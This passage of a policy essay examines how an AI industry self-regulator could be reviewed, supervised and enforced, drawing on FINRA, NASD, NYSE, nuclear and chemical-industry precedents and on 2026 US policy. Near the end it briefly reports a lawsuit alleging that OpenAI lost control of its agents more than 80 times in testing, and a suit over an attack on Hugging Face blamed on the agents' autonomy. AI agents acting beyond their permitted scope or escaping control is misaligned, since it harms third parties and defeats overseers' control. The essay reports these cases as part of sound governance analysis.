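This reply is persuasive for a horse race, but an AI ruling is much harder to review afresh. To decide for itself whether a model had crossed a biological threshold, an agency would need access to the model, people able to test it and perhaps the results of a trial with hundreds of novices. An agency without these would in practice have to defer to the self-regulator, even if the statute provided for a fresh review.

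The Constitution may not require more than that. In 2025 the Supreme Court upheld a private company's role in running a federal telecoms fund, and said it was enough that the company's recommendations needed the agency's approval, "regardless of how freely given". But an AI statute could meet that standard without giving anyone outside the industry more reason to trust the rulings.

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that adding public review to satisfy the Constitution undermines the case for self-regulation, because each approval and appeal brings back the delays that a private body was supposed to avoid. It recommends that private bodies write standards and run tests, while an agency either makes any decision to block a model or promptly reviews that decision before it takes effect. It also suggests that Congress set deadlines for review and say in advance whether a developer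 may release a model with temporary safeguards during an appeal.

That division looks sensible and fits the cases so far. Blocking a model differs from expelling a firm, but a model may be out of date within months, so a court could decide that a long block does harm that winning later would not repair. If the agency had to approve each block within, say, 14 days, and the model stayed under temporary safeguards until then, the private panel would not be using governmental power on its own. The agency could realistically meet that deadline only if its staff had followed the tests from the start.

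None of this would stop the voluntary body that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are planning. *Between Contract and Command*, a law review article on FINRA, distinguishes authority that firms accept by applying to join from quasi-governmental power, such as the power to expel a firm from the industry. It argues that the SEC or a court should review uses of quasi-governmental power afresh. The developers' body would have only the first kind of authority, so it could avoid the constitutional problem, but it would also lack an outside check like the SEC's.

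### A supervisor the president can dismiss

Fresh review by an agency was once partly insulated from politics because the president could remove many agency heads only for good cause. On 29 June 2026, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 in *Trump v. Slaughter* that this protection was unconstitutional for the FTC's commissioners. It treated deciding cases inside an agency as an executive power that the president must control. The same day, in a separate case, it upheld the protection for Federal Reserve governors. The FTC ruling leaves similar protections at dozens of other agencies legally vulnerable, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026).

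An AI developer that lost before a panel could lobby the White House while its appeal was pending. If the agency then cleared the model, outsiders could not easily tell whether the evidence or the lobbying had persuaded it. The White House could also press the agency to rule against a company the president disliked.

Thomas concludes that independence must now come from the self-regulator's own board, which the president cannot remove. This works only while courts regard the body as private. The Supreme Court has treated Amtrak, the passenger railway, as part of the government, partly because the government controls its board. If a statute let officials choose most of an AI body's governors, courts might treat the body the same way, and the president might then be able to dismiss those governors. Thomas would let the supervisor veto candidates but not choose them, which lowers that risk.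 The veto arrangement does not protect the appeal itself, since the agency would still make the final decision before a case reached the courts.

Congress could make an agency's reversals harder to manipulate. The Congressional Research Service suggests requiring a minimum number of commissioners to be present, or a supermajority to approve any action. On a commission balanced between parties, a supermajority would need at least one vote from the minority party. Such rules can also paralyse an agency, so Congress would have to specify what happens to a model when the commissioners cannot act. Publishing the agency's reasons would also help, because a reviewing court and outside experts could compare them with the evidence.

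The agency's own power to punish is also uncertain. On 10 November 2026 the Supreme Court heard a case about temporary worker visas in which a company argued that the government must go to court to enforce the law and cannot impose fines itself. The justices seemed divided (Totenberg and Hopz, 2026, *Supreme Court seems split over federal agencies' ability to fine*). A ruling for the company might force an AI supervisor to seek fines in court, but it would probably have less effect on a review of whether a model had crossed a threshold.

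### Who could appeal in an AI case

Saad had a strong reason to appeal because he had lost his career. A developer would have a similar motive if a panel blocked its model. But when a panel wrongly clears a model, the people in danger may not know that the case existed, and the participants may have no reason to object.

If only developers can appeal, clearances can become less credible, even when the reviewer is as accurate as the panel. The careful panel imagined earlier ruled "crossed" for 180 of the 200 models that had crossed the threshold and for 80 of the 800 that had not. Suppose developers appeal all these rulings to an agency that is also right 90% of the time and whose errors are independent of the panel's. The agency correctly clears 72 of the 80 models that had not crossed the threshold, but it also clears 18 of the 180 that had.

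Now suppose critics can also appeal. They challenge ten of the panel's 20 wrong clearances and, by mistake, 36 of its 720 correct ones. The agency reverses nine of the ten wrong clearances and about four of the 36 correct ones.

| | No appeals | Developers appeal | Critics appeal too |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Cleared, but had crossed | 20 | 38 | 29 |
| Cleared, and had not crossed | 720 | 792 | 788 |
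| **Chance of a crossing after a clearance** | **2.7%** | **4.6%** | **3.5%** |
| **Chance of a crossing after "crossed"** | **69%** | **95%** | **94%** |

When only developers can appeal, they benefit, and a final ruling that a model crossed the threshold becomes much more convincing. But the number of dangerous models that are cleared nearly doubles. Allowing critics to appeal as well undoes about half of that increase here, and would undo more if critics were better at identifying mistaken clearances.

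The supervisor is the easiest critic to give a power of review. The racing law already lets the FTC start a review itself, but only of a penalty. An AI statute could extend this power to clearances. But an agency under political pressure to help the industry might never use it, so others should have it too.

Evaluators know the evidence best, so if a panel cleared a model against an evaluator's advice, the evaluator could have the right to appeal to the agency. Some evaluators would defend their own results too stubbornly, but the agency could reject weak appeals quickly. The self-regulator's staff, who would already have seen the confidential evidence, could have the same right, as FINRA's staff did in the Schwab case. The body's board should not be able to punish staff for appealing.

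Staff at AI developers may know about problems that no evaluator has seen. Thomas proposes a committee of safety officers from all the companies, with direct access to the self-regulator's board. Its members could also be allowed to request a review confidentially, much as traders can put anonymous questions to the swap committees. In a small team, the employer would probably guess who had made the request, so members would also need legal protection.

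Rival firms have the money and skill to bring a strong appeal and a good reason to look for mistakes, but they would also be tempted to appeal just to delay a competitor. One answer is to let them submit evidence but allow only the reviewer to delay a release. They also should not see the competitor's confidential files, so their appeals would have to rely on public information or their own tests.

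A public advocate would be the best addition, because it would represent the people harmed by a miss. Many American states have an office that does this for households when a utility company asks to raise prices. An AI advocate would need engineers as well as lawyers, access to the full evidence, and funding fixed several years ahead. It could also take up complaints from groups such as the Midas Project, which spotted the problem with GPT-5.3-Codex but could not see OpenAI's test records. An advocate might try to prove its worth by appealing too often, so it should have to explain what the panel got wrong before a review begins.

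An AI body could automatically send any clearance that divided its panel to outside reviewers, even if nobody appealed, as the swap committees do with split votes.

Critics would have more trouble in the federal courts than at the agency. To sue in federal court, a person generally has to show a concrete injury that has happened or is about to happen, and a small added risk of a catastrophe may not qualify. Congress can let almost anyone appeal to an agency, but it cannot waive the injury requirement in court. A developer could therefore challenge a ruling of "crossed" in court, while a critic's challenge to a clearance might end at the agency, whose officials the president can dismiss. A rival that lost business because of the clearance might be able to sue, which is one reason not to exclude rivals completely.

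A release should wait for the appeal if the developer cannot undo it. The D.C. Circuit made FINRA wait before expelling Alpine because no later ruling could repair the damage. A developer can withdraw a model that runs on its own computers, so it could release one under temporary safeguards while the agency reviews the clearance. If it publishes the model's weights, anyone can keep a copy, so the review should come first.

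## Checking the self-regulator: investigations of NASD and the New York Stock Exchange

An appeal can correct a bad ruling, but it can't help when the self-regulator never opened a case. In 1996, the SEC found that the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD) had failed to act on widespread misconduct by its most powerful members, and in 2005 it found the same of the New York Stock Exchange. NASD took over part of the exchange's regulatory arm in 2007 and became FINRA.

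### Nasdaq's missing eighths

NASD regulated brokers and also owned the Nasdaq stock market. Competing dealers on Nasdaq each quoted a price at which they would buy a stock (the bid) and a higher price at which they would sell it (the ask). The gap between the best bid and the best ask, called the inside spread, was a cost to investors. Someone who bought 1,000 shares and immediately sold them would lose $125 if the spread was an eighth of a dollar and $250 if it was a quarter.

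Nasdaq dealers could quote most stocks in eighths of a dollar. But *Why Do NASDAQ Market Makers Avoid Odd-Eighth Quotes?* (Christie and Schultz, 1994) found that dealers almost never used the odd eighths (such as $20⅛ or $20⅜) in 70 of 100 actively traded stocks, including Apple. If every quote is an even eighth, the spread cannot be narrower than 25 cents. Trading activity and the other usual influences on spreads did not explain the pattern, so collusion among the dealers remained a possible explanation.

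Newspapers reported the study on 26 and 27 May 1994. *Why Did NASDAQ Market Makers Stop Avoiding Odd-8th Quotes* (Christie, Harris and Schultz, 1994) reports that on the 27th, dealers in Amgen, Cisco and Microsoft sharply increased their use of odd eighths, and average spreads in those stocks fell by nearly half. Publicity may not have been the only cause, because a NASD executive had urged dealers at a meeting three days earlier to narrow their spreads.

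Prices alone could not prove collusion. *Why Nasdaq market makers avoid odd-eighth quotes*, a reply to the study, attributed the pattern to economic differences between stocks and to preference trading, in which brokers send orders to a favoured dealer even if another dealer quotes a better price.

The SEC could get evidence that the economists could not. Its staff spent more than eighteen months on the case, took testimony from dozens of people, and went through thousands of hours of recorded phone calls subpoenaed from dealers. In August 1996, the SEC reported that dealers followed a convention of quoting a stock only in even eighths when they kept their own bids and asks for it at least 75 cents apart. Some dealers who broke the convention received harassing calls or found that other dealers would not trade with them. Before the publicity, more than 80% of the domestic stocks on Nasdaq's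 main list fitted the convention.

Instinet, a private trading system, also gave the staff something close to a controlled comparison. Dealers traded the same stocks there, at prices that did not affect what they charged the public, and used odd and even eighths almost equally. The Justice Department investigated separately and found no evidence of an express agreement among all the dealers. The SEC thought the convention harmed investors whether or not there had been such an agreement.

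NASD had known since 1990 of facts pointing to the convention. At a meeting that June, members of its trading committee described the phone calls, and the committee left the matter to a dealers' trade association. In 1992 a senior executive recommended in a memo to management that NASD protect dealers from harassment for offering better prices. NASD still did not investigate. It responded to the 1994 study with public denials and with research meant to discredit it. One contract with an outside economist let NASD prevent publication by paying $1,000.

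Dealers strongly influenced which cases NASD brought, because its staff needed permission from committees of industry members to start a disciplinary action. NASD energetically pursued small firms that the dealers disliked. When those firms filed several thousand complaints that dealers had refused to trade at the prices they had quoted, a committee set most of the complaints aside. From 1991 to 1994, NASD brought only six formal cases over such refusals against members of the New York Stock Exchange, which included the larger firms. In 1995, after learning of the SEC's concerns, it brought 13.

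NASD began separating regulation from the market business before the SEC ruled. A committee it appointed, led by former senator Warren Rudman, recommended the split in 1995. NASD then created one subsidiary to regulate and another to run Nasdaq, and people from outside the industry held half the seats on each board. In the 1996 settlement, NASD accepted a censure without admitting or denying the findings. It agreed to end the committees' veto over new cases, have professional hearing officers preside over disciplinary hearings, and build a record tracing each order from start to finish. It also committed $100 million over five years to surveillance and enforcement.

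The split addressed a real conflict, since NASD had seen wide spreads mainly as a problem for Nasdaq in competing with the New York exchange for listings. But the number of cases had already risen under the SEC's scrutiny, so the new structure did not cause that increase. Other reforms addressed the spreads directly. Simaan, Weaver and Whitcomb (2003) describe rules, phased in from January 1997, that included dealers' orders on systems such as Instinet in Nasdaq's public best prices. Dealers could no longer offer one another better prices on those systems without showing them to everyone.

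### Specialists on the New York floor

The New York Stock Exchange assigned each stock to a specialist, who matched customers' orders and was allowed to trade for their own firm only when the market needed it. If one customer would sell at $20.00 and another would buy at $20.05, the specialist was supposed to match them. A dishonest specialist could instead buy from the first at $20.00, sell to the second at $20.05, and keep five cents a share.

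Between 1999 and 2003, specialists at all seven firms on the exchange floor traded ahead of customers, costing them more than $158 million. In 2004 the firms agreed to give up that amount and pay $90 million in penalties. The SEC's *In the Matter of New York Stock Exchange, Inc* (2005) explains why the exchange had done so little about it.

The exchange's automated alerts covered only customer orders that had been waiting for a set time, at first 90 seconds and later 60. They also required a gap of at least 6.25 cents between the specialist's bid and ask, a setting the exchange kept for nearly a year and a half after it began pricing shares in single cents. With a bid of $20.00 and an ask of $20.05, the trades in the example would not have set off an alert.

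Even so, the system produced almost 4,000 alerts from 1999 to 2002. Analysts looked at only some of them, and judged about three-quarters of those to be likely violations. They referred about 200 for further investigation, and the investigators sent none to the enforcement division. The exchange issued six letters of admonition and 24 fines totaling about $17,500, or roughly $1 for every $9,000 that customers lost. The firms always said the trades were accidental. Investigators did not probe this claim, although trading ahead took several more keystrokes than the two needed to match orders.

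In 1999, the exchange's internal auditors had warned it about the 90-second setting. They had also objected in 1996 that analysts checked each firm on only one random day a month, and sometimes checked nothing because that day had no alerts. The surveillance department agreed to draw on a full week of alerts instead, but did not start until June 2002.

That month, the exchange began a wider study after discovering that one specialist had been cheating on a large scale. By December it knew that the practice was widespread. The exchange found the problem itself, but almost four years late. The SEC had not prevented the cheating either, although in June 1999, after an earlier scandal involving floor brokers, it had ordered the exchange to improve its surveillance of everyone on the floor, including specialists.

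On 12 April 2005, the SEC censured the exchange and brought cases against 20 specialists. The same day, prosecutors announced criminal charges against 15 current and former traders, according to the Los Angeles Times' *15 Big Board Floor Traders Indicted on Fraud Charges*. An SEC judge later cleared several specialists of securities fraud but found that they had broken the exchange's rules.

By then the exchange's constitution required all directors to be independent of its members and listed companies, and all but the chief executive to be independent of management. Its new chief regulatory officer reported to the board instead of management, and a board committee controlled the regulators' budget and pay. The SEC did not fine the exchange, partly because it had set aside $20 million to have outsiders audit its regulation every two years until 2011. The exchange chose the auditor, but SEC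 staff could object. Despite these reforms, the SEC brought another case against the exchange in 2014, the fourth in 15 years.

An AI body would not run a stock market, but it might lobby for the industry, sell a safety label to developers, or compete with another body for members. A separate organisation should do any of that work. Separating departments within one organisation is not enough, because the New York exchange was a nonprofit with its own regulatory division and still came under investigation. The body's staff also need to be able to open cases without members' permission, and an outside auditor should regularly examine the cases they close.

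### Complaints that FINRA is lenient

FINRA does not own a stock market, and most of its governors come from outside the industry, but critics still call it too soft. *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) collects several complaints. Senator Elizabeth Warren has repeatedly accused FINRA of favouring the firms that fund it. Whistleblowers say it does little about problem brokers at the largest firms. Brad Bennett, its former enforcement chief, has said its fines are too low and some large firms find it cheaper to pay them than to comply. The New York Stock Exchange's fines were also small when it tried to look tougher after 2005. The Los Angeles Times' *For NYSE Unit, It's Get Tough or Get Out* reported that the exchange's second-largest fine ever was $10 million, against Merrill Lynch, which earned more than that in a day.

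FINRA has also drawn criticism for not using its public "restricted firm" label. Every year, it applies numerical thresholds to firms' records of misconduct and similar events to find those that pose a high risk to investors. It can make a restricted firm set money aside in an account that the firm cannot freely use. Since June 2023, its rules have also allowed it to show the label to the public. SLCG, a consulting firm that advises securities litigators, found that FINRA had not publicly labelled any firm in the first year, and thought at least 13 deserved it.

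*Despite Rule Change, Finra's BrokerCheck Tags No Restricted Firms* reports that a FINRA spokesperson told Rozen the process for evaluating firms was "ongoing", but would not say whether FINRA had restricted any. The rule's stated purpose, quoted in BrokeAndBroker's *FINRA's Restricted Firm Rule*, is a better defence. The rule is meant to make firms change their behaviour before they receive the label, and a firm can avoid the consequences once by cutting staff, so an empty list might mean that the rule is working. SLCG's 13 firms are evidence against that, but SLCG worked from public records and has clients who benefit when FINRA looks weak.

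FINRA could resolve much of this suspicion by publishing how many firms met the numerical thresholds each year and why each one was not given the label. An AI body that never ruled that a threshold had been crossed would face the same suspicion, so it should publish how many models reached its alert scores and what happened to each.

Others object that self-regulators have too much power. In September 2025 the Washington Examiner ran an article calling for them to be abolished, on the grounds that they are unaccountable private bodies doing the government's work. A year later, an opinion piece in the same paper, *Trump's FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026), supported a self-regulator for AI but proposed that any compulsory scheme expire after five years unless Congress renewed it. The deadline would force a review even if no scandal had come to light, though the largest developers would be well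 placed to lobby for renewal.

### Could outsiders catch a lenient AI body?

In the Nasdaq case, outside economists saw the pattern in trading data, the press made it a public issue, and the SEC used subpoenas to find the cause. All three checks exist for AI, but in weaker forms.

Outsiders can test a model once it is on the market, and the Midas Project needed only published documents to challenge the release of GPT-5.3-Codex. But a panel would make far too few rulings for the kind of statistics that exposed the dealers. Suppose a dozen developers each submit three models a year. The careful panel imagined earlier would clear 74% of them, or about 27 of the 36, and the lenient panel would clear 88%, or about 32. If a real panel cleared 29, that would be only about 1.5 times as likely from a careful panel as from a lenient one. Even this comparison assumes that outsiders know what share of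 the models had really crossed the threshold. They would learn more from the details behind each ruling, such as the result of every test attempt, than from years of totals.

Many researchers would like to do this work, but they need the developer's permission to study an unreleased model, whereas Christie and Schultz did not need Nasdaq's. NASD's $1,000 clause is also a reason not to give an AI body any power to suppress research it pays for.

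AI developers' records could be even more useful than the dealers' tapes, because they can include an agent's written reasoning as well as its messages and actions. But they are hard to get. California's attorney general can issue subpoenas, but says that OpenAI's answers contained little. An industry body could make its members keep these records and hand them over on request. That would not help outsiders investigate the body itself, as the SEC had to do in both cases. A statute would need to give the supervisor access to both the developers' files and the body's.

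The law should also require the body to send its internal audits directly to the supervisor. NASD's executive and the exchange's auditors had described much of what was wrong years before the SEC acted. Staff might write less candidly if they knew the supervisor would read their work, so the law should protect them from retaliation.

### Who the supervisor answers to

A supervisor with subpoena power still has to be willing to use it against an industry that the government may want to help. The US government's main AI testing centre, which examined GPT-5.3-Codex, is part of the Commerce Department and is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026), a November Associated Press story carried by ABC News, cited two unnamed former officials who said that CAISSI officials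 had recently been told to report informally to a White House office. This fits Reuters' earlier *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which cited a report by The Information that three senior officials would answer to the president's science adviser and the national cyber director.

The centre was already weak, with $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, and no permanent leader. According to Kahn, the administration dropped its first choice as director, Colin Burns, within days of hiring him in April because he had worked for Anthropic. His successor resigned after about three months. Keeping out people who recently worked for a developer is a reasonable precaution if the same rule applies to everyone. Without a fixed rule, the White House can use a past employer to justify rejecting anyone it dislikes.

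Some people think that moving closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and money, but critics fear that officials will soften or bury findings that embarrass the industry. The centre has stopped publishing its reports on how safely particular AI systems perform, and members of Congress began asking why in August. The lack of published reports may matter more than the reporting line, because outsiders could check published tests whoever the centre's staff answered to, just as readers of the SEC's 1996 report could weigh the evidence against NASD.

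CAISSI may not end up supervising an AI self-regulator. Kahn cites a Bloomberg report that the administration was considering the SEC. According to Daws (2026), in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*, the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, may allow the industry to set up a self-regulatory body under the White House's plan. Clayton, a former SEC chair, knows how the SEC supervises such bodies, but intelligence agencies do much of their work in secret, so outsiders would find their supervision hard to trust. The SEC has experience disciplining self-regulators but not testing AI models. Since the Supreme Court's ruling on the FTC, moving supervision from one of these agencies to another would give it little dependable protection from the president.

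A safer arrangement would let more than one authority see the evidence. The SEC and the Justice Department investigated Nasdaq separately, and their findings agreed. Both are federal, so for AI the second authority should be one the president does not control. State attorneys general are the most practical choice, because they can already sue developers and several have shown they want to. They would need their own engineers, or the right to send the confidential files to an evaluator that neither the industry nor the White House chose.

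## Enforcing a ruling on companies that can ignore it or leave

A developer can ignore a panel's ruling and release the model even if the panel has honest members and good evidence. Whether the developer obeys depends largely on what it would lose by refusing.

### What makes a private ruling bind

Traders in credit default swaps follow the Determinations Committees' rulings because their contracts use those rulings to decide who pays. AI developers could sign a similar contract, promising to hold back any model the panel rules against and to pay a set sum if they break the promise. The sum would have to be large. Suppose a developer would gain $500 million by releasing a model two months early and expects an 80% chance of having to pay. Only a payment above $625 million would make the early release unprofitable. American courts often refuse to enforce payments that look like punishment,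 so the lawyers would have to justify the sum as a reasonable estimate of the harm from breaking the promise.

Brokerage firms obey FINRA because they would lose their market if it expelled them. No law makes an AI developer join an industry body before it sells a model, but customers and insurers could create some of the same pressure. An insurer could refuse to cover a developer that defied a ruling, and a government could refuse to buy from it. Either threat works only if the developer would lose more from it than from the delay that complying would cause. Publicity is easier to arrange, but the body must publish its rulings, and customers or investors must care about them.

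Law can strengthen all of these, for example by making insurance or membership compulsory. The chemical and nuclear industries each set up a system of self-regulation after a disaster, and the two systems differed mainly in how much of this outside pressure supported them.

### Responsible Care in the chemical industry

In 1984, a gas leak at a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Four years later, the main American chemical trade association started Responsible Care, a programme that all its members had to join and that committed them to codes of practice on matters such as pollution and plant safety. In its early years, the programme had no explicit penalties for members that fell short and did not require outside audits.

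Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested the programme in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). They used factories' reports of listed chemical releases from the federal Toxics Release Inventory and weighted each chemical by toxicity. They then compared each plant's releases with those expected for its size and industry, and tracked how members and non-members changed up to 1996. Members did not improve faster than non-members, and there was some evidence that they improved more slowly.

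Companies chose whether to join, so members and non-members may have differed in other ways. King and Lenox found that dirtier companies were more likely to be members, which could mean the programme attracted firms that needed a better image. Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger tried to correct for such differences in a 2013 study of more than 3,000 plants from 1988 to 2001. They estimated that joining raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16% relative to similar plants outside the programme. Plants report their own releases, so members could look worse if they reported more honestly. Even so, neither study found evidence that the early programme reduced pollution.

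One plausible explanation is that membership gave every company the same good name whether or not it spent money on cleaner plants. The association later required members to have their management systems certified by outside auditors. An AI body would risk the same problem if it let developers advertise their membership but didn't publish how each had performed.

### Confidential ratings in nuclear power

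American utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, months after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island. About every two years, a team that includes engineers from other utilities inspects each plant, and INPO then rates the plant from 1 (the best) to 5. INPO doesn't publish the ratings but shares them with the utilities' chief executives, who meet every year. At that meeting, a chief executive whose plant has done badly has to face the others.

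The ratings also affect what a utility pays for insurance from Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which the utilities jointly own. The insurer requires its members to belong to INPO. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), a public agency that can shut a plant, backs up both INPO and the insurer.

At the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, peer pressure from INPO worked only after the NRC had shut the plant. Joseph Rees recounts in his 1994 book *Hostages of Each Other* that INPO pressed the plant's owner, Philadelphia Electric, for years with little success. In March 1987 the NRC closed the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. With the plant closed and losing money, INPO sent the company a scathing assessment of its management, and its two top executives soon left.

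INPO's president, James Ellis, told a presidential commission in 2010 that a typical plant had about seven automatic emergency shutdowns a year in the early 1980s and now usually had none. It is hard to say how much of this improvement INPO caused, because the NRC also became stricter after Three Mile Island and every American nuclear utility joined INPO, leaving no non-members to compare them with. People usually judge INPO stronger than Responsible Care because it inspects plants itself and a bad rating has consequences, but the evidence for that judgment is mostly case histories and trends, which are weaker than the comparisons that count against Responsible Care.

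INPO defends its secrecy by arguing that plant staff speak more frankly to inspectors when their comments won't be published. In 1992 the D.C. Circuit helped protect that secrecy by ruling that the NRC could refuse Freedom of Information Act requests for reports that INPO had given it voluntarily.

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), the US industry's own safety body, keeps its plant ratings confidential. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio discovered that acid had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the pressure. Neither INPO nor the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had caught the damage in time. People living nearby had no published ratings to help them judge how often INPO missed such problems. A confidential rating may well make a plant safer, but it cannot be a credible ruling, because the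 outsiders it is meant to convince never see it.

### Would AI companies police one another?

Rees took his title from the idea that each utility depends on the others' safety, since one more accident could turn the public against every reactor. Federal law also ties the utilities together financially by requiring the owners of all other large reactors to contribute if an accident costs more than the plant's own insurance covers. Their contribution can exceed $100 million per reactor.

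When an accident at one company would hurt the whole industry, the company's peers together can have more reason to prevent it than the company does. Suppose one of a dozen AI developers could gain $500 million by releasing a model early, but the release adds a 0.5% chance of an accident that would cost every developer $20 billion. The developer's own expected loss is $100 million, so it would still expect to profit from the release. The other 11 would together expect to lose $1.1 billion, so they have good reason to stop the release if they have the means, as the utilities did through INPO.

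Public opinion could create such a shared risk in AI. *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports a September 2026 Reuters/Ipsos poll in which 73% of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm, and 55% said it would be good to slow development. People who already distrust the whole industry might well blame all of it for one company's disaster.

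But AI companies compete far more directly than the utilities did in 1979, when most were local monopolies. A utility lost no customers by teaching another to run a reactor safely, whereas an AI developer may gain customers when a rival has an accident or a delay. Nuclear accidents are also easy to trace to a plant, but if someone makes a weapon with help from several models, investigators may never learn which one provided the crucial help, and the developer responsible might escape blame. Congress could create a stronger common interest by making developers share the cost of a catastrophe, as reactor owners do. The contributions would need to depend on each company's safety record, or careful developers would subsidise careless ones.

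### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and Nvidia signed, and Elon Musk signed for xAI, though later announcements list his company SpaceX instead. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four commitments:

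- internal controls that monitor models' abilities and behaviour during training and deployment, and keep models from breaking into other systems
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work and that staff fix any problems
- an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the controls
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of these people and ensures that the company fixes the problems

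None of the accord's four measures requires a company to hold back a model or specifies who decides when the auditor and the company disagree. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. The accord leaves open whether the government should later turn the measures into law.

Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the White House lunch where the others agreed to the accord, but neither company signed. Stan (2026), in *‘This is a start’*, cites reports that Meta's Mark Zuckerberg drafted the text and circulated it beforehand. The accord set no penalties or timetable. Trump called it "morally binding", and Duball found no announced means of enforcing it. The Cato Institute's Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, welcomed it as a path toward self-regulation but thought it left other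 questions about governing frontier AI unanswered.

The timetable came on 3 December, after the companies met the White House's AI task force. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a roadmap for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will "aim" to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance. Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

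Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes the news outlet Semafor as saying that the meeting "adds heft" to the accord. It does to some extent, because reporters can easily check whether a company has hired an auditor by New Year, and missing a date agreed at the White House would embarrass the company. But a company could meet every deadline by hiring a lenient auditor and setting up a committee that meets only once.

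In October the task force told developers to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). Yet it has no statutory authority, as Stan notes in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (2026). The government could still press a company in other ways, such as cancelling its contracts, but nobody has said when it would. A developer facing a threat that depends on officials' mood has as much reason to stay on good terms with them as to obey the auditor.

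### California's SB 53

California's SB 53, which has had legal force since January 2026, covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. Most of its duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for each violation.

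*Trust but Verify* (Singer and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment think tank, explains the reasoning behind the law. Companies hold most of the technical knowledge, so the law relies on them to design their own safeguards and disclose their evidence, while public bodies check their claims. The approach also produces information for later laws and has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois.

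Its weakness is that it rewards vague promises. Suppose one developer promises not to release any model that succeeds at more than 20% of a named set of cyberattacks, and another promises "appropriate safeguards" for models with "significant" cyber capabilities. If both release a model that succeeds at 30%, the first has broken its framework, but the second can argue that it has not. A lawyer advising either company would therefore prefer the second wording. The Midas Project's complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex ran into this problem, because OpenAI replied that its clause was ambiguous.

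The law partly limits this. A framework must explain how the developer sets and assesses its thresholds, and the developer may not make materially false or misleading statements about how it manages catastrophic risk. If it materially changes the framework, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Singer and colleagues write that California, in carrying out the law, still has to choose how much detail to require. Requiring companies to state the test, the score and the consequence would remove much of the advantage of vagueness, though a company could still choose an easy test.

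No developer is publicly known to have paid a penalty under SB 53. The title page of California's November lawsuit against OpenAI does not mention SB 53, but the suit rests on a similar idea. The California Attorney General alleges that OpenAI misled the public with its assurances and "failed to comply with its own internal policies". The Attorney General also says the company recently admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If the state wins, a developer's public assurances could create liability even where SB 53 does not apply, which would also give companies a reason to promise less.

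Private plaintiffs have also sued over the attack on Hugging Face. Their class action relies on a computer-fraud law, and Duball reports that they also cite SB 53 to argue that OpenAI cannot use its agents' autonomy as a defense. SB 53 leaves enforcement of its own penalties to the attorney general.

SB 53 could still give an industry panel's rulings legal force. A developer could write into its published framework that it will obey the panel's rulings. If it then ignored one, it would probably be breaking the law as well as a private agreement. The maximum fine for one violation would be $1 million, only 0.2% of the $500 million gain in the earlier example, so the main deterrent would be a public case by the state. The developer could also delete the promise before an unwelcome ruling, unless the promise required long notice of any change and continued to cover every model already under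 review.

### When rivals agree to delay a model

Developers that jointly hold back a model may break antitrust law. The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, forbids competitors to agree on unreasonable restraints of trade, and an agreement about when to release products could be one. A company harmed by such an agreement can sue for three times its losses.

An agreement between competitors can break antitrust law even if their intentions are good. In 1978 the US Supreme Court considered a professional society's rule that stopped engineers from competing on price, which the society defended by arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Court rejected the argument that competition itself was dangerous and said that such a claim belonged before Congress. AI developers that agreed to slow down because competition was making them careless would be making much the same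 argument.

A 1982 case is closer to the work of a safety panel. An officer of the leading maker of a boiler safety device sat on a committee of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers. He helped draft a letter asking the society about devices like the one made by a smaller rival, Hydrolevel. His company then used the reply to tell customers that Hydrolevel's device was unsafe. The Supreme Court held the society liable, although it had not approved the scheme or profited from it. An AI panel that let OpenAI's engineers rule on a Google model would run a similar risk.

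Courts are usually more tolerant of safety standards that serve a real purpose and are applied fairly. The safest arrangement is for independent people to apply a pre-written rule to one company's model, give that company a hearing, and leave its rivals free to release their own models. This is another reason to keep developers off the panels. A 2004 federal law also gives some protection to standards bodies, but not to the companies that take part in them.

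The developers could ask the Justice Department to say in advance whether it would challenge their plan. Ruberry (2026) reports in *Trump unveils AI task force* that the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, which also enforces antitrust law, helps lead the White House task force. That might make a federal case less likely, but it would not stop a state or a competitor from suing. Only a statute could dependably protect the developers, and Congress could limit that protection to safety rulings that a public agency has reviewed.

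### Companies that leave or never join

A developer can avoid a ruling by resigning from the industry body before it is issued. FINRA guards against this by keeping the power to discipline a firm for two years after it leaves. An AI body could do the same by contract, requiring a year's notice of resignation and continuing pending cases after a member leaves. The standards body that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are planning would have to adopt these terms before its first dispute, because no member facing an unwelcome ruling would agree to them.

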